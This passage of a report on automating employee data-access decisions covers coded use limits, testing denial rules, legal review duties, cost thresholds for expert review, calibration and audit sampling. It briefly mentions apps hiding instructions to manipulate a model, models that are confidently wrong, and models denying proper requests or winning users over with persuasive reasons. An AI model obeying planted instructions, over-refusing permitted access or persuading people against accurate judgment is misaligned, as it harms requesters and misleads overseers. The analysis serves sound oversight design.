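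Clear codes could also reduce wrongful denials. Lawson writes in *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS* that committees often refuse too much when terms are unclear, because they fear liability for granting access.

Some limits do not fit the codes at all. The 2023 study compared the vocabulary with the limits on nearly 3,600 groups of NIH data. About 93% fitted fully, 3% fitted in part and 3% did not fit. For example, the vocabulary had a code for brain disease but none for "brain health". About 5% of the limits were unclear at first, and experts, most of them chairs of NIH committees, had to settle those. Even with perfect matching, people would have to interpret the roughly 7% of limits that did not fit fully.

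DUOS also checks the researcher separately from her purpose. Her institution can approve her in advance by issuing a "library card", so an official doesn't have to sign each request. Brackley could similarly confirm an analyst's training once a year instead of with every request.

The company could also replace its free-text box with a list of purposes. If "training staff" and "training software" were separate options, the product team's request for call recordings would no longer match a policy written for staff training. Employees could still lie about their purpose as easily with a list as with free text.

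### What 51 agreements in 51 cases can prove

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, report a test in which DUOS agreed with a human committee on all 51 requests. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If the true disagreement rate is *d* and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement is

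(1 − *d*)^51.

This falls to 5% when *d* is about 0.057, so with 95% confidence, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 5.7%. At Brackley's volume, that rate would mean 1,140 disagreements a day.

Australian BioCommons' *Technologies standards* gives a lower figure for the same algorithm, "over 90%" agreement in testing, but cites no study. Both this figure and the 95% agreement that NHGRI reported from its pilot are compatible with the 100% result. If the algorithm's true agreement rate were 95%, it would still get 51 out of 51 about 7% of the time. At 90%, the chance would be about 0.5%. The tests may also have used different committees and software versions, so the three figures may not measure the same rate.

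Agreement with a committee doesn't prove that either decision was right. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also don't report how many of the 51 requests the committee refused. If it approved all of them, a program that approved everything would have agreed with it just as often.

They argue that software should supplement committees, not replace them. Software suits decisions that depend on yes-or-no conditions, because it treats identical requests identically and records each one. Committees could then spend their limited time on complex applications, such as those with purposes that are hard to code, those from people without an institution behind them (citizen scientists, for example), and those for studies that could harm a community.

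Their argument rests on the idea that a fair procedure needs independent criteria for the right outcome and a process that reliably reaches it. They claim that software can apply the criteria "with perfect accuracy", but this is true only once the codes are right. Somebody also has to notice when an application is complex. A study that could stigmatize an ethnic group may have the same code (general research) as one that could not, so the application form has to ask about such risks separately.

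Because some people in the field have urged caution about full automation, Lawson and colleagues plan to automate requests gradually, starting with data released for general research. In the separate 2022 survey, committee members were most willing to accept automation for that kind of data. Brackley could also start with data that has few conditions attached.

### How written prohibitions go wrong

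Hard rules can be wrong, and a bad one may go unnoticed for a long time. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026), a preprint from October, studied a design in which a trained model proposes decisions and a fixed list of denial rules can overrule it. Engineers can prove that the software enforces the list correctly, but that proof doesn't show that the list is right.

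The researchers used five public access policies. Each has a description in ordinary language and a formal version that specifies whether each possible request is allowed. One of the researchers and three AI models from Anthropic wrote rules for denying requests, using only the descriptions. A program then checked each rule against every request the formal policy allows, out of as many as 794,250 possible requests. A rule was unsound if it blocked even one allowed request.

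When the description contained an explicit restriction, such as "only X may do this", between 50% and 70% of the rules that transcribed it were unsound, depending on who wrote them. The human author got 16 of 23 wrong, and the best of the three models got 18 of 36 wrong. If an organization had used any of the four sets of rules unchecked, it would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the possible requests that a policy allowed. The effect on the requests people actually make could be larger or smaller.

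A large bank's policy shows the cause. Its Rule 7 reads, "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices," but Rule 12 lets auditors read them. The "only" in Rule 7 applied just to the part of the policy about invoices. The obvious translation of Rule 7, a rule denying invoices to everyone outside sales, applied everywhere and blocked the auditors. For 97% of the wrongly blocked requests, some other rule allowed access.

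Narrowing the rules to the right organization repaired only 11 of 79 unsound rules, because most conflicts were between parts of the policy that had no label in the data.

An unsound rule is dangerous partly because it can look like an improvement to a team that measures only wrongful grants. In a simulation with the document-handling policy that includes the bank, the trained model granted 30% of improper requests. The unchecked rules cut this to 8% but raised the share of proper requests refused from 6% to 54%. With only the sound rules, wrongful grants fell from 30% to 28% and wrongful denials did not rise.

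Of the 113 rules the AI models wrote, 12 blocked nothing because they matched no possible request. One restricted registered private recipients of documents, but all 16 private recipients in the data were unregistered. An organization could use such a rule for years without noticing that it gave no protection.

A good rule can also fail when information is missing. In a policy the researchers invented, deleting facts about requests made the denial rules miss 60% of the requests they should have denied.

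The 50% to 70% range is not an estimate for Brackley's staff, because only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions and no working policy author took part. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati acknowledge both limitations. But the cause is probably common, since different teams in a large organization write different parts of its policy.

### Testing a rule before using it

Brackley should compare each new denial rule with everything its current policies allow. With 200 roles, 5,000 tables and three actions (read, change and delete), there are three million combinations, which software can check quickly. The researchers' checks of all five policies took about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop.

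A random sample is a poor substitute for checking every possible request. If a rule wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 has a 51% chance of including none of those 400.

When the check finds a conflict, either the new rule is too broad or the old permission was a mistake. The study treated the formal policy as correct, but Brackley can't, because some of its permissions were granted as carelessly as the ones for the payroll file. The data owner has to review each conflict and decide which is wrong.

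The company should also confirm that the rule blocks at least one possible request. Testers can then delete the facts the rule depends on, one at a time, and check that a request with a missing fact goes to a person instead of passing through.

Nobody can list every purpose that people might write in a free-text box, so Brackley can test a rule about purpose by applying it to last year's requests, then running it for a few weeks without enforcing it and recording what it would have blocked. Rules that grant access also need a test. Before using one, the owner should see a list of everyone who would gain access because of it.

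Any change to a policy can make an old rule wrong, so Brackley needs to repeat these tests whenever a policy changes.

### When the law requires a person

Laws or industry standards require a person to handle some requests. Five texts come up often, but they cover very different things.

| Text | Whom it binds | Does it cover ordinary data access by employees? | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
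| GDPR, Article 22 | Organizations that handle personal data under EU law | Rarely | Step in, on request, when software alone makes certain decisions with serious effects |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Usually not | Be able to oversee, override and stop the system |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health care providers, health plans and their contractors | Yes, for electronic health records | Review activity logs and access reports regularly |
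| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Businesses that handle payment card data | Yes, for systems with card data | Approve access, and review it at least every six months |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies; optional for most companies | Yes | Approve new accounts, and review accounts and privileges at intervals the agency sets |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. If Brackley's model denies an analyst access to a table, having to use a different one is hardly a significant effect on her. Suspending all her access might be significant if she could no longer work.

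The customers in the table are not normally the subject of that decision either. This changes when someone uses the data to make decisions about them, such as when a program automatically refuses refunds to customers it flags for suspected fraud.

The article permits such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Guidance that the European Data Protection Board endorsed in 2018 adds that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so an employee who approves everything would not be enough.

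Other parts of the GDPR do apply whenever an employee opens customers' records. Brackley must use personal data only for specified purposes, use no more of it than necessary, and keep it secure. None of these duties requires a person to approve each request, and masking or time limits can help Brackley meet them.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, whose makers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, resist automation bias and override their output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, but not deciding who may read a table. A tool that studies an employee's recent activity to infer why she wants data comes closer to monitoring and evaluating her, especially if her manager also uses the results to judge her work. Brackley should ask a lawyer before building such a tool.

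These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including those in employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, probably matters most to Brackley, because its stores take cards. Companies' contracts with banks and card networks require them to follow it. Assessors compare the access people have with documented approvals from authorized staff. A model could recommend who may see card data, but a fixed rule should therefore send every such request to a person.

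The standard also requires managers to acknowledge at each six-monthly review that the remaining access is appropriate. It requires a daily review, using automated tools, of logs from systems that hold card data.

HIPAA leaves more to the organization. It sets no interval for reviewing logs and does not require a person to read every entry. A hospital could use software to search for employees who opened a relative's record, then have someone investigate each match. Brackley would come under HIPAA if, for example, it ran a pharmacy in the United States.

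NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires designated people or roles to approve requests for new accounts, but does not require them to approve every later request for a table.

None of the five texts sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Brackley's managers could complete every six-monthly review on time and still revoke only 1.2% of the permissions they check, as managers did in the organization Baumer and colleagues describe.

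## Sending uncertain requests to experts when their time is limited

Fixed rules settle some requests, and the model decides the rest. Brackley's experts have time to read only a few of these. They should read those where a review is likely to prevent enough damage to justify the time it takes. That depends on how likely the request is to be improper, and on how much damage would result from approving an improper request or refusing a proper one.

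### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a request is improper, *G* the cost of a wrongful grant, *D* the cost of a wrongful denial and *r* the cost of a review. Granting the request has an expected cost of *pG*, and denying it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. If an expert who never makes mistakes reviews it, the cost is simply *r*. The cheapest policy is therefore to

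- grant if *p* < *r*/*G*,
- deny if *p* > 1 − *r*/*D*,
- and ask an expert if *p* lies between the two.

Suppose a wrongful grant costs Brackley $10,000 on average and a wrongful denial costs $100. A review costs $15, about $10 for ten minutes of the expert's time and $5 for the requester's wait. The system should then grant a request without review only if fewer than 15 in 10,000 such requests are improper, but it can deny one without review if at least 85% are.

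A single confidence threshold would work badly here. If the system asked an expert only when the model was less than 90% sure, it would grant a request with a 5% chance of being improper, accepting an average loss of $500 to avoid a $15 review. It would also spend $15 reviewing a request with an 88% chance of being improper, although denying it without review would cost only $12 on average.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, in which a classifier declines to answer when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that such a classifier doesn't need an exact probability, because it only has to determine which side of the limit a case is on. If the limit is 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the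 probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But Brackley's lower limit is so close to zero that the system has to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.002.

The costs should also vary with the data. If wrongly granting access to a table would cost only $100, the lower limit rises to 0.15. For the payroll file, where the same mistake would cost $200,000, the limit falls to 0.000075. No model can reliably estimate a probability that small, so a hard rule that sends every payroll request to a person makes more sense.

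### When there are too many requests to review

At $15 per review, the rule may send experts more requests than they can read. A review then costs more than $15, because an expert who reads one request has to leave another unread. If reading the other request would have saved $50, Brackley should set *r* to 50. The limits become 0.005 and 0.5, so the system decides more requests alone, both below the lower limit and above the upper one.

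Economists call this higher value a shadow price. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that when each person or model must handle a fixed share of the cases, the best assignment subtracts a shadow price for each one's time from their expected accuracy on a case, then gives the case to whoever has the highest result. Brackley can find its price by raising *r* until the number of requests between the limits matches the number its experts can read. If the price reaches about $99, no review is worth its cost, and the system should grant requests below a probability of about 0.01 and deny the rest.

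Franc and colleagues prove that three different goals lead to the same kind of rule: minimizing total cost, automating as many decisions as possible at a given error rate, and minimizing errors when the system must decide a given share of cases. The system acts alone when its expected loss is below some limit and asks a person when it is above. A manager who prefers not to assign a cost to each review can therefore fix the number of reviews instead, but she still has to decide how much worse a wrongful grant is than a wrongful denial.

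### When reviewers make mistakes

Real experts miss some improper requests and refuse some proper ones. If an expert grants a share *a* of the improper requests she reviews and refuses a share *b* of the proper ones, a review costs

*r* + *paG* + (1 − *p*)*bD*.

Setting this equal to the cost of granting gives the new lower limit:

(*r* + *bD*) / [(1 − *a*)*G* + *bD*].

Setting it equal to the cost of denying gives the new upper limit:

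[(1 − *b*)*D* − *r*] / [(1 − *b*)*D* + *aG*].

If the expert misses 20% of improper requests and refuses 5% of proper ones, a review prevents less harm, so the lowest risk that justifies one rises from 0.0015 to about 0.0025.

The upper limit falls much further, from 0.85 to about 0.04. When the model would deny an improper request, asking this expert creates a 20% chance that she will grant it, and that mistake is 100 times as bad as refusing a proper request. Unless a request is more than 96% likely to be proper, Brackley does better to deny it than to ask her, which counts strongly against the plan to have people review every denial.

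### A test with phone permissions

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at ETH Zurich and Huawei, reports the most detailed public test of confidence thresholds for access decisions. The study looked at phone apps' requests to use the camera, microphone, contacts and so on. The 307 participants who provided usable data, from the United States and Britain, each wrote a short statement about their privacy preferences and then decided a series of requests, making 14,682 decisions in total.

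The study used 14 well-known apps and 111 requests. For 27 of the requests, participants also saw a situation, such as pressing a button to phone a driver. The researchers considered six requests essential to what the user was doing and six clearly unnecessary.

Six language models that had not seen anyone's preferences agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the requests. All six models allowed every essential request. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six unnecessary ones, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. When the researchers gave GPT-4o each person's statement, its agreement with that person's decisions rose from 66.5% to 70.4% on average. Agreement with individual people ranged from 22% to 100%.

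The statements also made GPT-4o more cautious. It allowed something the user had refused in 10.4% of cases, down from 16.4%, and refused something the user had allowed in 19.2%, up from 17.2%.

Groschupp and colleagues then tried separate thresholds for allowing and denying. They measured GPT-4o's confidence by the probability it assigned to the word it chose. In their main example, the system accepted a decision to allow only at 100% confidence and a decision to deny at 50% or more. It left all other cases to the user. The system decided 64.3% of cases alone and never allowed anything the user had refused, but in 30% of the cases it decided, it denied something the user had allowed.

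The absence of wrongful grants is less impressive because the system seems to have granted almost no requests on its own. When a model chooses between two options, its choice normally has a probability of at least 50%, so the system accepted practically every denial. The published rates imply that GPT-4o denied about 64% of all requests, and these denials account for nearly everything the system decided alone. Probably fewer than one in 100 of the system's automatic decisions granted access. They also agreed with users only 70.4% of the time, which was no better than without thresholds.

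At Brackley, where 99% of requests are proper, the same setting would send nearly all 19,414 daily grants to the experts. Brackley would need a lower threshold for granting and would have to accept some wrongful grants. The study is more useful for showing that the two thresholds should differ, which the cost rule also implies.

The researchers examined the thresholds on the same decisions they used to report the results, so the zero might not recur on new requests. Users were also an imperfect standard. They refused the clearly unnecessary requests only 55% of the time, so a grant the user would have made could still be a bad one. Phone users decide about their own data, whereas Brackley's employees ask for data about customers and colleagues. The researchers also warn that a model may know much less about a company's internal systems than about popular apps.

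They also assumed that apps would not try to manipulate the model, for example by hiding instructions in their descriptions. Confidence scores offer little protection against this, because an attacker who can change the model's answer may also be able to raise its confidence score.

Some models gave no usable measure of confidence. GPT-4o's confidence was higher when more participants agreed with its decision (a correlation of 0.51), but GPT-4.1's confidence was unrelated to agreement (−0.02), and GPT-5's probabilities were unavailable. Brackley would therefore have to retest its thresholds whenever it changed models.

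### Whether a confidence score means what it appears to

The cost rule needs probabilities, but a model's confidence score may not be a probability. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. If 1,000 decisions each have a calibrated score of 99%, about 990 should be correct.

Brackley can check this by having experts judge past decisions with similar scores. Suppose the model scored 4,000 grants as 99.9% likely to be correct, and experts find that 16 of them were wrongful. The probability of a wrongful grant in this group is then about 0.004 instead of 0.001. This is above the lower limit, so such requests should go to an expert despite their high score. Brackley can correct the score by replacing 99.9% with 99.6%, but reviewing the 4,000 grants takes 667 hours of expert time.

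*UCCI* (2026), a paper on passing cases from cheaper models to more expensive ones, likewise treats raw probabilities as unreliable until someone has corrected them. Where a model doesn't reveal its probabilities, people can ask it to state its confidence. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average of

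(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and someone who guessed among four answers and always gave a confidence of 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score, 0.367, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so these differences do not come from calibration alone. Still, a model can evidently answer many questions correctly even when its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are correct.

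A model's confidence may also be least accurate on the requests where Brackley most needs it to be accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. A correction that Brackley calculates from routine requests could therefore be wrong for unusual ones.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for choosing which requests to review. One percent of Brackley's requests are improper, so a program that gave every request a 1% chance of being improper would be calibrated, but all the requests would have the same score. Calibration is also measured on average over a group, so a score of 0.001 can be right for 10,000 requests overall even if one in 20 of the requests for call recordings among them is improper.

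If Brackley only wants to fill a fixed number of review slots, and all mistakes of a given kind do equal harm, its scores need to rank cases correctly by risk but don't need to be calibrated, as Franc and colleagues show. Brackley does need calibrated probabilities to compare a doubtful request for supplier prices with a less doubtful one for home addresses, because the two mistakes would do different amounts of harm and it has to multiply each probability by that harm.

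### What the statistical guarantees cover

In selective classification, a model answers only when its score passes a threshold. Designers measure its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides without a person, and its error rate on those cases. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the model made errors on 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 2.6% were wrong. An expert reviewing the other 243 answers would have seen about 64 of the 89 errors.

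The 427 most confident answers contained no errors, but this does not establish that the error rate is low enough for Brackley. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%, more than four times Brackley's lower limit of 0.15%.

A threshold alone does not guarantee a limit on future errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to add this guarantee. The system's designers take a set of cases with known answers and calculate the error rate among accepted answers at each possible threshold. They add a margin for chance to each rate to get an upper bound, then choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping that bound below a target. With high probability, the error rate among accepted answers will then stay below the target.

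For Brackley to make such a guarantee, its experts would have to check about 2,000 automatic grants and find no errors, which would take 333 hours. This would show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.15% of automatic grants are wrongful. If they found a single error, they would have to check about 3,160 grants in total to show the same thing.

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. Brackley would take past requests with known answers and record the probability the model assigned to each right answer. It would then choose a cutoff that about 99% of those probabilities reach. For a new request, the system keeps every answer, "grant" or "deny", whose probability reaches the cutoff. If exactly one answer remains, the system applies it, but if both or neither remain, an expert decides. The system will keep the right answer at least 99% of the time, provided new requests resemble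 the old ones.

That figure is an average over all requests. Since 99% of Brackley's requests are proper, a system that granted everything would meet it. Brackley can calculate a separate cutoff for improper requests, but for a 99% guarantee it would need at least 99 known examples of them. It cannot use only the improper requests the model denied, because the ones the model wrongly granted may look quite different. Experts would have to read about 9,900 randomly chosen requests to find 99 improper ones, which would take one person 275 working days.

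Both guarantees also require that the experts' answers are correct and that requests stay similar over time. A reorganization, a new data set or a popular new phrase in justifications can suddenly make the threshold invalid without changing the confidence the software reports.

### Errors the model is confident about

A wrong answer with a high confidence score can pass the threshold without expert review. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how common these errors are in five families of open models, before and after the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Both versions of each model answered about 22,000 factual questions, many about obscure people and things.

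After this training, the number of wrong answers with at least 95% confidence rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because the trained models gave more high-confidence answers, both right and wrong. But confidence also became less informative. According to the published counts, the share of answers with at least 95% confidence that were wrong rose from under 4% before the training to between 10% and 26% afterwards.

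Asking the model the same question several times often doesn't help either. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers for each of these errors, and in 68% of cases the trained models repeated the same false answer. They also tested a common method that treats disagreement among repeated answers as a sign of error. Its ability to separate right from wrong answers fell from 0.78 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

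These were fairly small models answering trivia, so the rates may be very different for a larger model reading Brackley's policies. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also reports that results generally improve if designers add a second program trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal activity. Brackley could do that only if it can inspect the model's internal activity.

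But better scores can't help when the model lacks the decisive fact. If it doesn't know that a buyer has resigned, it should be just as confident about his request as about any other buyer's. The error-rate guarantee described above accounts for confident errors because they appear among the cases with known answers. If there are too many, no threshold will meet the target and the system will automate less. The guarantee doesn't identify individual errors, so Brackley has to look for them afterwards among the unreviewed decisions.

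### What 24 experts can do at Brackley

Suppose Brackley has 24 experts who can each review 36 requests a day, or 864 in total. To keep the example simple, assume the model decides all 20,000 requests, as in the earlier table. An obvious plan is to have the experts review all 586 denials, since most of those are wrong, and the 278 grants with the highest estimated risk.

The model makes ten wrongful grants a day. If experts reviewed 278 grants a day chosen at random, they would expect to find 0.14 wrongful ones a day, or about one a week. Suppose the company instead ranks grants by risk, and six of the ten wrongful grants are among the top 278. Experts would then find one for every 7.7 hours of review instead of every 324. The same work would catch about 42 times as many wrongful grants, though four would remain among the 19,136 grants that nobody reads.

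The rest of the plan makes sense only if the experts are accurate enough. The table uses the costs from the start of this section. The "fallible" experts miss 20% of improper requests and refuse 5% of proper ones.

| What experts review each day | Wrongful grants left | Wrongful denials left | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 396 | $139,600 |
| All denials and 278 random grants, perfect experts | 9.9 | 0 | $111,500 |
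| All denials and the 278 riskiest grants, perfect experts | 4 | 0 | $53,000 |
| All denials and the 278 riskiest grants, fallible experts | 43 | 33 | $448,300 |
| Only the 278 riskiest grants, fallible experts | 5.2 | 410 | $97,100 |

If experts miss 20% of improper requests, having them review every denial is much worse than having no review. The model correctly denies 190 improper requests a day, and the experts would grant 38 of them. At these costs, reviewing every denial is justified only if experts overturn fewer than about 1.5% of the correct denials.

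Experts may do better than 20% here, because the model has already flagged the request as improper and people tend to accept its advice. Brackley should measure this with test requests that the model has correctly denied. It can also require a new fact, such as the manager's confirmation that the project exists, before experts can overturn a denial. This would leave more wrongful denials in place, but each costs only $100.

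Another solution is to review denials only where a wrongful grant would do little harm. When experts can make mistakes, reviewing an average denial is worthwhile only if a wrongful grant would cost less than about $760. Experts would then spend their time on less sensitive data, where they can safely reverse the model's overly cautious denials.

If Brackley stopped reviewing denials, the experts could read 586 more grants. At these error rates, that would be worthwhile only if those 586 included at least 1.5 of the four remaining wrongful grants. Otherwise the experts should do other work, such as fixing the policies and records that cause the errors.

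All these figures depend on the claim that the ranking finds six in ten wrongful grants. The experts wouldn't know about the four it misses, so a ranking can look excellent because its designers count only the errors it finds.

### Giving each request to the right expert

The 24 experts have different expertise. A payroll specialist may be excellent at spotting improper requests for pay data but no better than the model at judging requests for call recordings. Sorting by confidence alone misses these differences because it is based only on how likely the model is to be wrong.

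Learning-to-defer methods also estimate how likely the person is to be right. As Wu and colleagues explain, when an expert's time is limited, she should get the cases where she improves most on the alternative, which may not be the hardest ones. For example, if the model decides one kind of request correctly 50% of the time and she manages 55%, her review raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. On an easier kind, where the model is right 80% of the time and she is right 99% of the time, it raises accuracy by 19 points.

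The same logic applies to dividing requests between people. Suppose a senior expert catches 95% of improper payroll requests and 90% of improper requests for recordings, while a new colleague catches 90% and 50%. If the two kinds are equally common and each person can handle only one kind, the senior expert should take the recordings, even though she is better at payroll. Together they then catch 90% of improper requests, compared with 72.5% if they swapped.

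*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that assigns bank fraud alerts to analysts. One model estimates whether an application is fraudulent, and a second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A third component then assigns a batch of cases at once, without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. The system can learn from ordinary records in which only one analyst judged each case, whereas some earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every case.

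The method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the other methods tested. But the nine analysts and the bank data were simulated. Real analysts get tired, learn from colleagues and change jobs. The underlying theory guarantees the best possible assignment only as the amount of data grows without limit, and 24 experts who each see a few dozen cases a day will not produce much data on rare kinds of request.

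Alves and colleagues also advise against training the main model to ignore the cases that experts usually handle. If those experts are ill, the model has to decide the requests it is least trained to handle.

Wu and colleagues tested a version of this method that learns as it assigns cases. It made fewer errors than random assignment with the same workloads in all their experiments, including one in which a person and an image-recognition program shared the work of identifying noisy pictures. Assigning cases in batches of 100 gave slightly better results than assigning them one at a time. Brackley could assign requests in batches every half hour, but urgent requests would have to wait for the next batch. The method received the correct answer immediately after each decision, which rarely happens with access requests.

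The system should also send experts fewer requests when their queue is long. If all 24 are busy every minute, requests will pile up. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) counts the expert's time and the delay for everyone further back in the queue as part of a review's burden. This burden changes from moment to moment, and as the queue grows, the system escalates only the more doubtful cases. In tests with exam questions, this method helped a lot when experts were slow, but not when they finished each case before the next arrived.

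Their system also has to learn how reliable each confidence level is, but it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. If the first few answers at an unreliable level happen to be correct, an ordinary system may stop sending such cases to experts and never correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming each level is unreliable until enough evidence shows otherwise.

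A system that has to learn how accurate each confidence level is does worse than an ideal system that already knows, but the total gap provably grows only slowly with the number of cases. The ideal system sees only the same confidence levels, though, so it also lets confident errors through. The proof assumes that experts are always right and that the mix of cases doesn't change.

An organization that adopts a moving limit should be careful about who knows how it works. If the system grants more requests without expert review when experts are busy, an employee who wants the payroll file can ask at a busy time, such as Monday morning. Brackley could prevent this by letting the limit move only for data that would do little harm if the wrong person saw it.

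### Letting people appeal

Brackley can also have experts review only the denials that requesters appeal. Suppose requesters appeal 70% of the model's wrong denials and 10% of its correct ones. The experts would then receive 296 appeals a day instead of 586 denials, and 6% of the appealed requests would be improper, compared with 32% of all denied requests.

Reviewing only appealed denials also makes the experts' mistakes less dangerous. At the costs above, reviewing appeals does more good than harm if experts overturn fewer than about 11% of the correct denials they review, whereas reviewing every denial requires them to stay below 1.5%. Experts who wrongly overturn 20% would still do more harm than good, so the requester should have to provide a fact that someone can check.

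However, this would leave 119 people a day without access they should have had. New employees may not know they can appeal, and others may be afraid to. A software agent could instead appeal every denial, unless an employee has to approve its appeals.

The explanation given with a denial also affects who appeals. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons. When participants had allowed something the model denied, they accepted the denial in 60% of responses after reading the reasons and still disagreed in 31%. Some had probably overlooked a real risk, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model was right or merely persuasive. A denial at Brackley should therefore include the rule or missing fact behind it, so that the requester can check whether it applies.

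Appeals, like complaints, reveal wrongful denials but not wrongful grants. To catch some wrongful grants, the company could notify the data owner of each grant and let her object. This might work for the call recordings, whose owner sees a few requests a day, but an owner who received hundreds of notices would soon stop reading them.

This imbalance becomes a problem if Brackley uses successful appeals to retrain the model. Each one is a request the model should have granted, so the model will gradually learn to grant more. Complaints will fall, and the company may take that as proof that the model has improved. To prevent this, the training data must also include wrongful grants, which Brackley's own staff will have to find.

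## Auditing the decisions no person reviewed

Brackley's 24 experts read the 278 grants that look riskiest each day and, in the example, find six of the ten wrongful grants. Nobody reads the other 19,136, which include the remaining four. A real company could find out about those four only by also checking decisions it had never sent to an expert.

### Why reviewed cases give the wrong error rate

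If Brackley's managers estimated the error rate from what the experts see, they would get 2.2%, or six wrongful grants out of 278. Applying that rate to all 19,414 grants would give them 419 wrongful grants a day instead of ten. If they counted only the errors the experts found, they would get six.

The experts read those 278 grants because they looked risky, so the managers can learn little about the rest from the results. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. People establish the right answer, or label, only for cases that an earlier decision selected, and those cases differ from the others. Even after ten years of reading the riskiest grants, the experts would still know nothing about requests that always look safe, such as the resigning buyer's.

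The number of errors reported can even fall when the system gets worse. If an update made the ranking less accurate, so that the top 278 grants included only two of the ten wrongful ones, the experts would report two errors a day instead of six. Managers might see this as progress, although the number of uncaught wrongful grants would have doubled from four to eight.

### Drawing a random sample

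Brackley can avoid this problem with an audit sample, a set of already decided cases that people check to estimate the error rate. Software picks the cases at random from all the grants nobody reviewed, so a grant that looked safe is as likely to be picked as a doubtful one.

An auditor often knows more than anyone did when the model made the decision. A month after the decision, the personnel record shows that the buyer has left, and the access log shows what he opened before leaving. But a wrongful grant does more harm the longer it lasts, so Brackley might check each sampled grant the next day and review its access log again after a month.

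A sample with no errors is the easiest result to interpret. If an auditor finds no errors in a large random sample of *n* grants, Brackley can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, by the same calculation used for the 51 DUOS cases. For 3,000 grants, that limit is 0.1%.

A rate of 0.1% would still mean 19 wrongful grants a day out of 19,136. The true rate in the example is about 0.02%, so a sample of 3,000 contains 0.6 wrongful grants on average and none about half the time. An auditor who finds none cannot tell whether the model makes four such errors a day or 19.

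An expert who spends ten minutes on each grant would need 500 hours, or 83 working days, to check 3,000 grants. To estimate the true error rate to within about half its value, she would need to find around 16 errors, which would mean checking about 76,500 grants over more than eight years.

Random audits also catch very few errors directly. An expert who checks 36 grants a day comes across a wrongful one about once every 133 working days. Brackley would pay her mainly to measure the error rate and discover kinds of error nobody had thought of.

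Her mistakes also affect the estimate. If she misses 40% of the wrongful grants she checks, finding no errors in 3,000 grants shows only that the rate is below about 0.17%. If she also mistakes 1% of proper grants for wrongful ones, she will report about 30 errors in a sample that probably contains one or none. Someone else should confirm each apparent error before Brackley counts it.

Brackley should audit denials too, which takes much less time. If experts review only the denials that people appeal, 290 denials a day go unread, and 119 of them are wrong. An auditor who checks 50 of the unread denials would find about 20 errors in a little over eight hours.

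### Sampling sensitive data more heavily

The auditor can find more of the serious errors by dividing the unreviewed grants into groups and sampling each group separately, a method called stratified sampling.

Suppose 2,000 of the 19,136 daily grants are for sensitive data, including three of the four wrongful grants. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 314 sensitive grants. If the auditor instead checks 1,500 sensitive and 1,500 ordinary grants, the chance that she finds no wrongful grants falls from 53% to about 10%.

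She then has to correct for having checked so many sensitive grants. If a group has *N* grants a day and she finds *k* wrongful ones among the *n* she checks, that group probably has *Nk*/*n* wrongful grants a day. She adds up the groups:

*N*₁*k*₁/*n*₁ + *N*₂*k*₂/*n*₂.

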